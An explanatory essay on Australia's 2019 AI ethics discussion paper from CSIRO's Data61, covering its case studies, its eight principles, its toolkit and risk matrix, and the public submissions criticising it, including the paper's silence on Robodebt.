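# Australia's 2019 AI ethics discussion paper and the eight AI Ethics Principles

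## What was the discussion paper, and why was it written?

*Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework* is a discussion paper on how Australian businesses and public bodies should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues (2019) wrote it at Data61, the data and digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The Department of Industry, Innovation and Science paid for the work and released the paper on 5 April 2019 to open a public consultation. The paper proposed eight principles and a toolkit of measures for applying them. More than 130 written submissions followed, and in November 2019 the government published a revised set of eight voluntary principles.

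The official purpose of the discussion paper was to build public trust in AI. Karen Andrews, the Minister for Industry, Science and Technology, said in the launch release, *Seeking feedback on ethics of artificial intelligence*, that the community had to be able to "trust that AI applications are safe, secure and reliable". Much of the release is also about jobs and economic growth, and the paper had both aims too. Dawson and colleagues hoped that "AI for a fairer go" (a "fair go" is the Australian phrase for equal treatment) would protect people's rights and give the country a competitive advantage.

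Australia also had some catching up to do. Dawson and colleagues counted 14 countries and international organisations that had announced a total of A$86 billion for AI programs, and they devoted a chapter to existing ethical frameworks, including the European Commission's draft guidelines and Google's company principles. Within Australia, the New South Wales government had announced plans for its own AI ethics policy a week earlier, according to iTnews' *Federal govt to create AI ethics guidelines*, and the Australian Human Rights Commission was already working on a report about human rights and technology.

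### The money and the people

The funding came from the federal budget of May 2018. Computerworld reported a total of A$29.9 million over four years for AI and machine learning, and the minister used the same figure at the launch. The individual allocations add up to that total. The Department of Industry, Innovation and Science's *Portfolio Budget Statements 2018-19* (2018) put the Department's share at about $26.1 million, and the yearly amounts in ICT Career's *Budget brings STEM boost* add up to $2.3 million for CSIRO and $1.5 million for the Department of Education and Training.

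Very little of this money was for ethics. The Cooperative Research Centres Program, which supports joint projects between businesses and researchers, got $25.0 million. The remaining $4.9 million or so had to cover PhD scholarships, AI learning in schools, a technology roadmap, a standards framework and the ethics framework. Anna Johnston, the director of the consultancy Salinger Privacy (2019), therefore had the scale wrong when she later complained that the government's final principles had used up "a big chunk of $29.9M". At the time, Information Age reported the objection that even the full sum was small, because South Korea, the United Kingdom, France, India and China had all recently invested far more.

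Eight people wrote the paper, with Dawson and Emma Schleiger as joint first authors and Stefan Hajkowicz as the contact for correspondence. They thanked a steering committee of experts from industry, government and community organisations, but did not name its members. They named four reviewers: Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at Data61 and the University of New South Wales; Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the same university; the philosopher Julian Savulescu, of Oxford and Monash; and Cecilia Etulain of the Alfred Hospital. Walsh was therefore reviewing work from his own organisation. The Department, which sponsored the paper, also had close ties to CSIRO. Both belong to the same ministerial portfolio, and they are described as co-developers of the paper in the foreword to a later AI roadmap from CSIRO's Data61.

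### The workshops

Before publishing the paper, Dawson and colleagues held workshops in Melbourne, Sydney, Brisbane and Perth for 91 invited people. Of these, 62% came from industry, 22% from universities and 16% from government. The breakdown has no category for community groups, unions or people subject to automated decisions, although community organisations were represented on the steering committee.

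Each workshop opened with a presentation, which participants could question. They then discussed the biggest opportunities for Australia in adopting AI and what might help or hinder that adoption. Only in a second session did they turn to reducing risks and spreading the benefits. (The appendix mentions feedback on "both reports", so the workshops probably served the technology roadmap too, which might explain why opportunity came first.)

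The themes reflect who attended. Participants wanted Australia to concentrate its AI investment on a few strategic areas. They worried about a shortage of skilled workers and of large Australian datasets, and they asked for much closer cooperation between industry and researchers. They wanted a way to comply with data privacy rules without slowing AI down. The use of AI for environmental problems came up in every session. Participants also warned that over-regulation could deprive Australia of a leading role, and preferred "nimble and responsive frameworks". Dawson and colleagues expanded on this concern in their introduction, writing that heavy rules might drive innovation offshore and hurt small Australian companies, while established multinationals had the resources to cope.

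### What counted as AI

Dawson and colleagues defined AI as a collection of related technologies that solve problems autonomously and perform tasks towards defined objectives "without explicit guidance from a human being". The definition covers neural networks and deep learning, and they said it also covers less sophisticated automated decision systems, because those can also have large effects on people.

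Some readers objected to starting with any definition of AI. The University of Melbourne's response to the consultation, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argued that other digital technologies raise the same problems of privacy, fairness and harm. It added that a framework for AI alone gives organisations a reason to call their products something else. It suggested a wider category, such as "automated decision-making".

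The paper excludes military AI and covers only "narrow" AI, meaning systems that perform a specific function. Dawson and colleagues left out "general" AI, which would be comparable to human intelligence across a range of fields, because they did not think it likely by 2030. In their executive summary, they go further and call it unlikely in the coming few decades.

### Arguing from cases

The paper contains little moral theory. It examines real uses of AI and data, many of which had gone badly, to identify what would have helped. In *Artificial intelligence in Australia needs to get ethical*, Schleiger and Hajkowicz (2019) described the aim as working out where things went wrong so that nobody repeats the mistakes. The paper includes seventeen labelled case studies. A summary table lists three of them beside the relevant principles, one each from the chapters on data, automated decisions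 and predicting behaviour.

The first concerns health data. In 2016 a dataset of de-identified health records, which had been stripped of details that would reveal whose they were, went up on the Australian government's open data website. Researchers found that they could identify individuals by combining it with other public information, and the government quickly took it down. Dawson and colleagues concluded that data that is harmless alone can be revealing when combined with other data, and that AI raises the risk because it is good at finding patterns. The point about AI is reasonable, but it goes beyond the case, since nothing in their account suggests that the researchers used AI.

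The discussion paper also mentioned a government bill that would make it an offence to deliberately re-identify such data. The University of Melbourne thought the ban could make matters worse by stopping Australian researchers from openly finding weaknesses while people with bad intentions carried on.

In the second case, the school district of Houston, Texas, used a proprietary system to score teachers on their students' test results over time, and dismissed teachers it rated ineffective. The software's owners treated the algorithm as a trade secret, so nobody else could check the scores. The teachers' union sued, and the court treated this secrecy as a potential violation of the teachers' civil rights. The judge, Stephen Smith, wrote that "Algorithms are human creations, and subject to error like any other human endeavour." The district settled and stopped using the system.

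Dawson and colleagues asked what people need to know about an algorithm to hold someone accountable for it, rather than concluding that every algorithm must be fully explainable. They argued that an explanation of every internal step may be too complicated to help anyone, much as a description of brain chemistry would not explain why somebody chose a particular meal. They also pointed to rights of appeal, such as those in the United Kingdom, where a person subject to a fully automated decision has a month to ask the organisation to reconsider it or make a new decision that is not solely automated.

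The facts were largely undisputed in the third case, which concerned COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It gives each defendant a risk score out of ten based on 137 questions. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, found that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. It also found that white defendants were about twice as likely as black defendants to face new charges after being labelled low-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool was not biased because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate.

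Both can be right. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a tool sorts 100 people from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, and reoffend | 30 | 15 |
| High risk, but do not reoffend | 20 | 10 |
| Low risk, but reoffend | 10 | 15 |
| Low risk, and do not reoffend | 40 | 60 |

The tool is fair by Northpointe's kind of test, because a high-risk label means a 60% chance of reoffending in either group (30 out of 50, and 15 out of 25) and a low-risk label means a 20% chance. It is not fair by ProPublica's kind of test, which compares the people who never reoffend. The tool gave a high-risk label to 20 out of 60 of them in group A (one in three), but only 10 out of 70 in group B (one in seven). The opposite mistake also favours group B, since the tool rated half of that group's reoffenders as low risk, compared with a quarter of group A's.

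The gap appears because the two groups reoffend at different overall rates, 40% and 30%. While that difference remains, an imperfect tool cannot give its labels the same meaning in both groups and also make both kinds of mistake equally often in each. Without giving the arithmetic, Dawson and colleagues wrote that some measures of fairness contradict each other, so designers will sometimes have to choose between them and should be ready to justify the choice. They also warned that a company's internal review can miss a serious problem if the reviewers share the designers' assumptions about fairness. This seems to me the best result of the case-study method, since a principle that only required fairness would not have revealed it.

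### Where the paper stood on law

Dawson and colleagues started from existing law. Australia is a party to seven core human rights agreements, and it has federal laws against discrimination based on age, disability, race and sex, as well as a Privacy Act dating from 1988. They thought an ethics framework should help people apply existing law to new technology, not rewrite it. They also quoted a 1999 social security law that lets a computer program make decisions but legally treats each one as made by the head of the department. They took this to mean that a person with authority must always answer for what the system decides.

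*Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework* took a middle position on new regulation, rejecting both over-regulation and a laissez-faire approach. It argued that an ethics framework would not ensure safe use on its own and would have to work alongside laws, standards and codes of conduct. It said that blocking AI was no more realistic than cutting off the internet, though there might be reason to ban particularly harmful technologies. It left any law reform to the bodies responsible for each field.

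The discussion paper offers little evidence that regulation is dangerous. Besides the worries raised in the workshops, it claims that slow regulatory change had already held back potentially life-saving AI. Its only source for this claim is a 2017 BBC report titled "Google DeepMind NHS app test broke UK privacy law", which seems to describe a breach of existing law rather than a delay caused by regulation.

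The paper's account of privacy law also had problems. In the submission that Salinger Privacy published, Johnston and two other privacy specialists objected that the paper treats consent as the foundation of privacy law, when it is one of several exceptions to the law's limits on using personal information. They also disputed its account of Cambridge Analytica, a firm that reportedly used data from millions of Facebook users for political advertising. Dawson and colleagues had used the scandal to show that following the letter of the law may not be enough, but the British and Canadian privacy regulators had found that Facebook broke the law.

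### The missing Australian case

Only two of the seventeen case studies are set in Australia: the health dataset, and a research project that modelled crime hotspots in Brisbane. The chapter on automated decisions has no Australian case study, although Australia had a very large example at the time, known as Robodebt. Monash DeepNeuron's *General Ethical Guidelines* describe how, between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated system to check the wages of people on welfare payments, as part of an attempt to automate debt collection.

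The paper never names or describes Robodebt, although the scheme was within its scope because its definition of AI explicitly includes automated decision systems. It does discuss closely related issues. Dawson and colleagues quoted the social security law on computer decisions and endorsed older government guidance that agencies should fully automate only decisions that need no discretion. They also noted that automated decisions by government departments had already caused trouble in Australian courts, but cited a news report about the tax office. After discussing the Houston case, they predicted that similar cases "will likely emerge in Australia in future".

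The only trace of Robodebt is in the reference list. Reference 15 is a 2017 report by the Australian Senate's Community Affairs Committee from its inquiry into Robodebt, which the report calls the "Better Management of the Social Welfare System initiative". Dawson and colleagues cited it only in the summary table, as the source for the Houston teachers case, and the note under the table attributes it to the "US Senate". The full account of the Houston case, later in the paper, cites an American court news service. The citation in the table is clearly an error, but nothing in the paper explains how it got there or why Robodebt is not discussed.

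The government eventually consulted the public about its use of automated decision-making systems such as Robodebt. In its submission to the Attorney-General's Department, the Human Technology Institute (2025) at the University of Technology Sydney named Robodebt as the impetus for the consultation.

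## What principles and tools did the paper propose?

Most of the discussion paper's proposals are in its seventh chapter, which sets out eight principles, nine kinds of measures for applying them, and a sample method for rating risk. Dawson and colleagues described the principles as "goals that define whether an AI system is operating ethically", and wanted organisations to consider all eight throughout a system's design and use. The principles were "intended as a guide only", and an organisation could ignore them without penalty as long as it obeyed existing law.

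### The eight principles

| Principle | What it required |
|---|---|
| 1. Generates net benefits | The system's benefits for people must exceed its costs. |
| 2. Do no harm | Nobody may design a civilian AI system to harm or deceive people, and those who introduce one should keep bad outcomes to a minimum. |
| 3. Regulatory and legal compliance | The system must comply with every relevant law, regulation and government obligation, from international to local. |
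| 4. Privacy protection | Any system, whether or not it uses AI, must keep private data safe and confidential, and must prevent data breaches that could cause harm. |
| 5. Fairness | Developing or using the system must not lead to unfair discrimination against individuals, communities or groups. The training data (the examples a system learns from) needs particular care. |
| 6. Transparency and explainability | People must receive notice when an algorithm affects them, and should receive information about what it bases its decisions on. |
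| 7. Contestability | A person affected by an algorithm must have an efficient way to challenge its use or its output. |
| 8. Accountability | The people and organisations that create and introduce an algorithm should be identifiable, and should answer for its effects. |

Only the first principle addresses whether a system is worth having at all. It does not include a method for weighing benefits against costs. The Australian Academy of Science and researchers at the Australian National University objected in a joint submission, *Comments on “Artificial Intelligence”*, that the first principle allows some harm and so contradicts the second.

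One of the paper's medical cases shows how hard it can be to weigh benefits against harms. A Chinese program that analyses the brain activity of coma patients correctly predicted seven recoveries that doctors had thought unlikely. Dawson and colleagues argued that using such predictions to direct scarce hospital resources to the patients most likely to recover would save more lives overall. They also thought that families of patients with low scores should be able to continue treatment if resources allowed. In a separate discussion of Indigenous knowledge, they wanted the benefits and harms to include the effects on the communities that supply the knowledge.

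The "do no harm" principle is weaker than its name suggests, as Salinger Privacy complained. It forbids people from designing AI to cause harm, but only requires them to minimise other harm. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, shows the difference. Microsoft did not design Tay to offend anyone, but took it offline within 24 hours because it was publishing racist and sexist tweets. Tay would have met the first requirement but not the second, because Microsoft had not developed its filter for abusive material well enough.

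The compliance principle adds nothing to what the law already requires, but it may be a useful reminder for organisations that buy AI from abroad, where the developers may have worked to different rules. The privacy principle is much stricter, since it requires organisations to prevent harmful breaches, not just take reasonable care. Equifax, an American credit reporting agency, would have failed on both prevention and reasonable care. A breach there in 2017 affected at least 145.5 million people, although a software patch that could have prevented it had been available for months.

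The word "unfair" matters in the fairness principle because treating groups differently is not always wrong. Dawson and colleagues pointed out that a program for assessing skin cancer risk, for example, has to consider skin tone. Their clearest example of unfair treatment is a recruitment tool that Amazon trained on ten years of job applications, most of them apparently from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women" and favoured verbs such as "executed", which were more common on men's résumés. This example fits the principle's emphasis on training data. Elsewhere they warn that even accurate data can produce unfair results if it describes an unfair situation, but the principle leaves this out.

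The first requirement of the transparency principle is that people know about the algorithm. New Orleans failed to meet it. The data company Palantir helped the city's police assemble a database that reportedly covered about 1% of residents, and six years later even some city council members did not know about the program. The second requirement covers only the information that goes into a decision, not how the algorithm gets from that information to a result. The consultant and visiting professor Roger Clarke (2019), in *Submission re AI Report*, noted that the principle's heading includes "explainability" but the text does not provide for it.

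The contestability principle would have given the dismissed Houston teachers a way to challenge their scores without going to court, but it does not specify who should hear a challenge or whether a human must hear it. Accountability has a similar gap. When an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the car had a human supervisor on board, and several other technology companies had designed components of it. The principle would hold accountable everyone responsible for creating and introducing the system, but it does not specify how to divide the blame among them. It is also the only one of the eight principles that does not contain the word "must".

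### Two versions of the text

The paper prints the principles twice, and the two versions do not quite match. In the executive summary, people can challenge any algorithm that "impacts" them. In chapter 7, it has to be one that "significantly impacts" them. The summary also makes people accountable for an algorithm's effects "even if the impacts are unintended", a clause that is missing from chapter 7. (A third difference is trivial: chapter 7 adds the words "to a person" to the end of the privacy principle.)

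Dawson and colleagues did not explain the differences or say which version they preferred. Schleiger and Hajkowicz used the broader wording from the summary when they presented the principles to the public two weeks after the launch. The consultation asked whether the principles were the right ones, so respondents could have been judging different texts.

Without the word "significantly", the summary, read literally, would require a way to appeal against film recommendations and the order of search results. Chapter 7 is more practical and closer to the European Union's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions only where they have legal or similarly significant effects. But the chapter does not define what counts as significant, and the organisation running the algorithm would presumably decide.

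The missing clause about unintended effects probably matters less, because "the impacts of that algorithm" would normally include unintended ones. It would still have been worth keeping, since most of the harm in the case studies was unintended. When Amazon introduced same-day delivery in some American cities, it chose neighbourhoods that already had many Amazon customers, which largely excluded neighbourhoods where most residents were not white. Dawson and colleagues accepted that Amazon had not meant to do this but still classed it as indirect discrimination.

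### The toolkit

Chapter 7 contains practical advice for anyone responsible for designing, developing or deploying an AI system that deals with people. They could choose whichever of the nine tools suited their case, and none was compulsory. Schleiger and Hajkowicz wrote only that the tools "could be used" to support the principles. The government did not promise anything stronger. Computerworld reported at the launch that the principles and practical measures to follow the consultation would also serve "as a guide".

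Before it started using a system, an organisation could carry out an impact assessment, examining how the system might affect people, directly or indirectly, and planning how to reduce any harm. The assessment would be in a form that others could audit. Dawson and colleagues took their main example from the AI Now Institute, an American research group that was urging New York City to adopt its version. Under that scheme, public agencies would publish a list of the automated systems that significantly affect people and build enough expertise to evaluate the systems they buy. They would also let outside researchers audit their automated systems and give the public a chance to dispute their use.

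The second tool is a review, in which specialists inside or outside the organisation check a system against ethical principles and Australian law. Dawson and colleagues considered this especially important for AI bought from overseas. Software can do part of the work, and IBM had released a free tool that tests other algorithms for accuracy and fairness. They warned that such tools would need close scrutiny too, in case the tools had the same flaws they were supposed to find.

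Risk assessments identify the uses of AI that need extra attention, such as those affecting vulnerable people. The paper's example is a social impact statement, in which developers consider who an algorithm will affect and who is responsible for those effects. The paper also raises the objection that the standard checks should perhaps be rigorous enough for every system, whatever its risk. It does not answer this objection, and it presents its own risk assessment a few pages later.

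Three of the tools would depend mainly on governments, universities and industry bodies:

- **Best practice guidelines** would give developers and users advice that is easy to update as the technology changes. The model was the set of guides that the Fair Work Ombudsman, a federal workplace agency, publishes for employers and employees.
- **Industry standards** would come with training and possibly certification. Australia certifies electricians, plumbers and people who repair air conditioners, but data scientists had no agreed accreditation, even though their algorithms can have large effects on the public. Alan Finkel, the country's Chief Scientist, had proposed voluntary certification of ethical AI by qualified experts.
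- **Collaboration** between businesses and universities would help to produce AI that is "ethical by design". The executive summary includes demographic diversity among developers under this heading. Chapter 7 leaves that out and mostly discusses research funding, intellectual property and PhD students, so its link to ethics is rather thin.

The next two tools apply once a system is running. Monitoring means regularly checking whether the system is accurate, fair and suitable, and whether its original goals still make sense. The toolkit gives no example, but the paper's discussion of facial recognition by police in South Wales could serve as one. Researchers found that only 3% of the system's matches were accurate at first, but that this rose to 46% over the course of the project, so a single check at either point would have given a poor picture of its overall performance.

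Recourse mechanisms let people appeal against decisions that harm them, as European and British data protection law already allowed for some automated decisions. Dawson and colleagues thought appeals mattered most where nobody can work out how a system reached its decision. They added that people harmed by a faulty system might demand compensation, which would complicate matters.

The last tool, consultation, lets the public and specialists discuss a system's ethical problems. The paper linked it to net benefits, on the grounds that developers and regulators need to know what Australians want from AI. For instance, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had revised its report on ethical design after public feedback.

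### The risk matrix

The paper's sample risk assessment has three parts. In the first, a risk matrix combines the likelihood of a harm with the seriousness of its consequence:

| Consequence | Rare | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Low | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Minor | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | High | High | High |
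| Major | High | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Critical | High | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme |

The second part is a table of risk factors, to help users choose the right row and column. It has columns for privacy, fairness, physical harm, contestability, accountability, legal compliance, transparency and the number of people affected. Each column runs from insignificant to critical. The third part lists actions for each rating:

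| Rating | Suggested actions |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitor the system internally, test it and review industry standards. |
| Moderate | Monitor and test it, look for ways to lower the risk and write a plan for doing so. Carry out an impact assessment and both internal and external reviews. |
| High | Do all of this with external monitoring as well. Consult specialists, get legal advice, and talk to industry partners and government bodies about best practice. Prepare a detailed plan for appeals and opting out, with extra staff to handle them. |
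| Extreme | None. The paper simply calls the risk unacceptable. |

For example, an Australian education department might use software to score 5,000 teachers on their students' test results and dismiss those with the lowest scores. The harm to assess is that a good teacher loses their job because of a wrong score. If teachers cannot opt out or appeal, the consequence is critical in the contestability column. If the harm is also "possible", the rating is extreme, so the department should not use the system. The rating would fall to high only if the harm were "rare".

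Now suppose the department lets teachers appeal to a panel that can overturn a score. Teachers still can't easily opt out, which counts as a major consequence. If harm is "possible", the risk is now rated high, and the department could go ahead with the precautions in the table. But if harm is "likely", the rating is extreme again despite the appeals. This is sensible, because a right of appeal should not excuse a system that is often wrong.

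The likelihood of the harm is much harder to decide. Dawson and colleagues did not define "rare" or "likely", or say whether the words refer to each person or to everyone the system affects. If the software wrongly selects one good teacher in a thousand for dismissal, the harm might be rare for any particular teacher. But among 5,000 good teachers, the department should expect about five such mistakes, and the chance of at least one is over 99% if the mistakes are independent. Even with the appeals panel, the system's risk is therefore high if likelihood is judged for each teacher, and extreme if it is judged for all of them together. Dawson and colleagues did write that severe effects on just one person would still be a major or critical consequence, which makes the second reading hard to dismiss.

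The table of risk factors does not settle the question. The paper labels two of its columns, legal compliance and transparency, as measures of likelihood, but grades them in the same words as the consequences. If nobody can explain the teachers' scores and reviews are of little help, the transparency grade is "major", which is not a likelihood. A user could match the table's five rows to the five likelihoods in order. Inexplicable scores would then make the harm "likely" and the rating extreme. If the department reviewed unexpected scores until it understood them, and encouraged outside review, the harm would be "possible" and the rating high. That seems reasonable, but the paper does not suggest it. The paper also does not explain what to do when the columns disagree, as they would here, because the software would be graded critical for contestability if there were no appeal route, but insignificant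 for physical harm.

The table of consequences never uses the grade "moderate", so anyone following it would skip the middle row of the matrix and go straight from minor to major. A major consequence rates at least high, however rare the harm. Using a large number of people's private data counts as major, so a shop that recommends products to its many customers would need legal advice, external monitoring and a detailed appeals plan. The matrix also has identical columns for "likely" and "almost certain" harms.

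The table also changes or omits some of the principles. Its fairness column measures effects on human rights and how easily people can opt out, but doesn't mention discrimination or training data. A careful user might still include discrimination, since freedom from it is a human right. The legal column relies heavily on consent, which is one reason Salinger Privacy called the framework "not fit for purpose".

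The table has no column for net benefits, so the education department would get the same rating whether its software greatly improved teaching or achieved nothing. Medical AI is rated especially harshly because using a major database of health data counts as a critical consequence. A diagnostic program that relied on one would be an unacceptable risk unless harm was rare, even if the program saved many lives. Yet the paper presents medical AI as one of the technology's great benefits.

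Dawson and colleagues called this a preliminary guide and "just one example framework", which could not replace versions tailored to each use of AI. They also invited readers to suggest how to put ethical AI into practice. A tailored version could easily correct the mismatched grades. Adding net benefits would be harder because neither the principles nor the toolkit explains how to measure them.

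## What did the public submissions say?

The Department ran the consultation on its website from 5 April to 31 May 2019. People could answer a survey, upload a written submission or do both. The survey had seven questions and a space for further comments. The Department asked whether the eight principles were the right ones and whether they reflected the values of the Australian public. It also asked organisations whether the principles would suit their customers and suppliers, whether the toolkit would help them, and what other support they needed. The last two questions were about existing models of good practice and any ethical issues the paper had missed. Many respondents also wrote about whether the principles should be voluntary, which none of the questions covered.

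*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reports that the Department received more than 130 written submissions and published 116 of them with their authors' permission. Some arrived late. The Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National University (ANU) sent theirs on 7 June, and the federal privacy regulator's is dated 24 June.

Lyons and colleagues grouped the 65 submissions that discussed contestability or related topics by who wrote them. Academics, universities and research institutes wrote 23, large organisations and smaller businesses 19, industry associations and professional bodies 10, individuals 6, community organisations 4 and government bodies 3. The researchers warned that many voices were missing and said future research should include the vulnerable communities that automated decisions affect most.

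Others did write about those communities. The University of Melbourne wanted Indigenous Australians to help develop the technology, and pointed out that people in small or scattered populations are easier to re-identify from anonymised data. It also wanted a principle that new technology should be accessible to people with disabilities. But these comments do not replace hearing from the people themselves. Caetano and Simpson-Young (2019), in *Gradient Institute's submission to the public consultation*, said that answering the question about Australian values needed a much broader set of opinions than those of the paper's readers.

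The Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) called the discussion paper "an excellent piece of work". The telecommunications industry body Communications Alliance (2019) found it "constructive and balanced in tone", and Caetano and Simpson-Young thought it a good start. Clarke, however, considered it vital that the government not adopt the paper.

### The trouble with net benefits

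The principle that an AI system's benefits must exceed its costs drew criticism from human rights advocates, academics and industry. The digital rights organisation Access Now (2019) argued that the principle would let a benefit to society outweigh any harm to an individual. It asked whether a system that harms only welfare recipients becomes acceptable because it saves other people money. Under human rights law, some harms are never permissible, whatever the benefit, and trade-offs between rights are exceptions. Access Now also pointed out that the paper's own chapter on surveillance warns against treating a person as "one more cog in service of a goal", which a test of net benefits alone would allow.

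This objection is strong against the first principle but weaker against all eight together. Access Now assumed that the first principle had priority over the others, while Dawson and colleagues had asked organisations to consider them all. The principles on harm and fairness would count against the welfare system in Access Now's example. But the discussion paper does not explain how to make trade-offs between competing objectives, as Caetano and Simpson-Young complained.

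Access Now wanted to replace the first principle with a rule against accepting possible human rights violations in exchange for any benefit. It also wanted the second principle, "do no harm", to forbid AI systems from causing or worsening harm, intentionally or not. Caetano and Simpson-Young thought even the existing second principle could be too strict, because it would discourage a system that improved thousands of lives but slightly harmed one person. They preferred to merge the two principles into one about promoting wellbeing and reducing harm.

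The Australian Academy of Science and ANU also rejected a ban on all harm, since every technology harms somebody. They argued for comparing an AI system's harms and benefits with those of the people it would replace. That comparison is useful, but it combines everyone's harms and benefits, so it does not answer Access Now's question about who bears the harm.

Some submissions also raised practical objections. The University of Melbourne pointed out that an organisation may have good reason to try a new technology without being sure that it will do more good than harm. The university thought the test should concern intended harm and foreseeable consequences. The Communications Alliance worried that a short-term calculation would discourage research, which can be expensive long before it produces any benefit.

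Access Now and industry also disagreed about unintended harm. Access Now praised the accountability principle for covering unintended effects. The Communications Alliance called the same principle "not realistic", because someone who releases an open-source model cannot predict or even find out everything that others will do with it. It wanted accountability only for effects that were reasonably foreseeable when the developer created or released the system.

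Both were responding to the wording in the executive summary, not chapter 7. The Communications Alliance also asked the Department to limit contestability to significant impacts, apparently without realising that chapter 7 already did so. The mismatch between the two versions therefore affected the consultation.

### Too few principles, or too many?

Clarke thought the paper had far too few principles. He had analysed about 30 sets of AI principles from around the world and combined them into a list of 50. By his count, the discussion paper covered only 12 of these, or 24%, while the European Commission's guidelines covered 74%. He judged the eight principles without the surrounding chapters because he expected many organisations to read only the principles. The score is a useful check for omissions, but it gives every item on Clarke's list the same weight and favours longer documents.

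Clarke traced the omissions to a weak analysis of risk. He wanted the paper to examine systematically how AI causes harm. In his account, people delegate decisions to machines that should not make them, and make unsafe assumptions about the quality and meaning of data. They may also use an inference method that does not suit the problem or that nobody can explain. Finally, responsibility becomes unclear between the laboratory that develops a system and the organisation that uses it.

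The Australian Academy of Science and ANU called the principles "an ad hoc aggregation" of those in similar reports, with no stated foundation, and doubted that any general set would work. They compared AI to the internal combustion engine, another general-purpose technology, and argued that it would make little sense to certify such engines without considering whether they power leaf blowers or tanks. Instead of a longer list, they recommended dividing the uses of AI by how much is at stake, how independently the system acts, and whether it serves an individual, a company or a government. For example, a person using an AI dating app may be free to choose partners on almost any basis, while a company has much less freedom to discriminate and a government plausibly has none.

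Where principles were still useful, the Academy of Science and ANU wanted fewer of them. They argued that transparency, explainability and contestability matter only because they contribute to accountability, so one principle could cover all four.

Caetano and Simpson-Young also thought that the list mixed up values with ways of achieving them. They proposed three basic values: wellbeing, fairness and autonomy. Privacy, transparency and contestability would become requirements or desirable properties. For instance, they noted that passengers trust aeroplanes without understanding how they work, so an explanation is only one way to provide assurance. (The comparison works only if somebody qualified can inspect the machine, which was often the problem in the paper's case studies.)

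Their main addition was autonomy. They argued that a system could produce great and fairly distributed wellbeing, and potentially satisfy all eight principles, without giving people any choice about using it. The contestability principle would offer some protection by letting people challenge the use of an algorithm, but it would not give them a choice about whether to take part.

Caetano and Simpson-Young wanted developers to state their ethical goals mathematically, because a computer cannot follow an instruction such as "be fair". A company might program its pricing system to maximise profit while keeping the profit margins on men and women within 10% of each other. Stating the goal this precisely also shows what the company is giving up to achieve it.

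They applied the same thinking to the risk matrix, objecting that average risk can hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an agency automates benefit decisions for 10,000 people and wrongly cuts off 100 of them, 80 of whom belong to a group of 500 with irregular incomes. The overall error rate is 1%, but it is 16% in that group and about 0.2% for everyone else. The paper's matrix does not require anyone to check for differences between groups.

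The University of Melbourne was more favourable. It supported, with some reservations, every principle except net benefits, and suggested adding four: consent and reasonable expectations, accessibility, enforceability, and remedies for people whom AI treats unfairly. It also wanted the framework to cover robustness, because changing a few pixels that a person would not notice can make an AI system misread an image. The Communications Alliance asked for a principle on security. McKay, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, thought legitimacy was missing, since a criminal justice system depends on public trust in its authority.

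### Getting privacy law right

The discussion paper's errors about privacy law could have led AI developers to miss legal limits on using personal information, as Anna Johnston, Nicole Stephensen and Nicole Hunt explained in Salinger Privacy's submission. A hospital, for example, collects records to treat its patients. Using the same records to train an AI system is a secondary purpose, which the law does not allow unless an exception applies. Asking every patient for consent is rarely practical, and developers often cannot say in advance what they will find, so patients would not know what they were agreeing to. That usually leaves the exceptions for research, which are narrow and can require an ethics committee to weigh the public interest.

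People who knew the law well supported the three specialists. One of them, the former federal Privacy Commissioner Malcolm Crompton, added his name to their submission. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (2019), which enforces the Privacy Act, made several of the same corrections more politely. It wrote that the paper did not always describe the Act accurately, and suggested that future reports consider factors other than consent. This agreement suggests that the criticism was about more than terminology.

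The University of Melbourne referred the Department to the Salinger Privacy submission but also wanted to add consent to the principles. The two positions are fairly close, because the university wanted to judge consent by what people could reasonably expect and accept. Its reasons were that a worker may have little choice about agreeing to use an app and that few people understand what will happen to their data. Johnston and her co-authors also questioned whether consent to AI could be informed. Access Now was more confident in consent and wanted the law to require it more often, as part of a general right to data protection.

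### Binding law or flexible guidance?

The Law Council of Australia (2019), which represents the legal profession, wanted AI to have "an enforceable, rights-based foundation". In a passage that Lyons and colleagues quoted, it argued that there could be "no proper form of contestability without enforceability". Without enforcement, a person whose challenge an organisation refuses to hear cannot take it elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to the other principles, because an organisation that faces no penalty for ignoring them can choose to follow only the convenient ones.

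Access Now regarded ethics guidelines as only a first step and called for binding legislation. It stressed that Australia had no national human rights charter and no general right to privacy, so complying with existing law would leave large gaps. The CPRC, a consumer research centre, supported an ethics framework alongside stronger consumer protection laws. The Academy of Science and ANU worried that work on AI ethics was focusing too much on voluntary norms, but they wanted laws for particular uses of AI rather than a single law covering all AI.

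Among business groups, the Communications Alliance made the best case for flexibility. It argued that AI was changing too quickly for detailed rules, and that new regulation could add cost and complexity where existing laws worked. It wanted the government to intervene only after a proven market failure, and to begin with guidelines for individual sectors. It also gave examples of AI that hardly needs an ethics framework, such as software that reduces interference on a radio network or adjusts a phone camera's exposure.

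These examples are a good argument against applying the same rules to every use of AI, but they do not show that high-stakes uses need no rules. The market failure test is also of little use for assessing government, because people cannot switch to a competing welfare agency. Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, two academics quoted by Lyons and colleagues, wanted a higher standard for government decisions for this reason.

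The discussion paper left out Robodebt, a scheme that Access Now called a "cautionary tale" for government services. Caetano and Simpson-Young explained that the welfare agency Centrelink had estimated debts by averaging, without properly measuring the uncertainty this introduced. As a result, it sent large numbers of automated notices that often greatly overstated what people owed.

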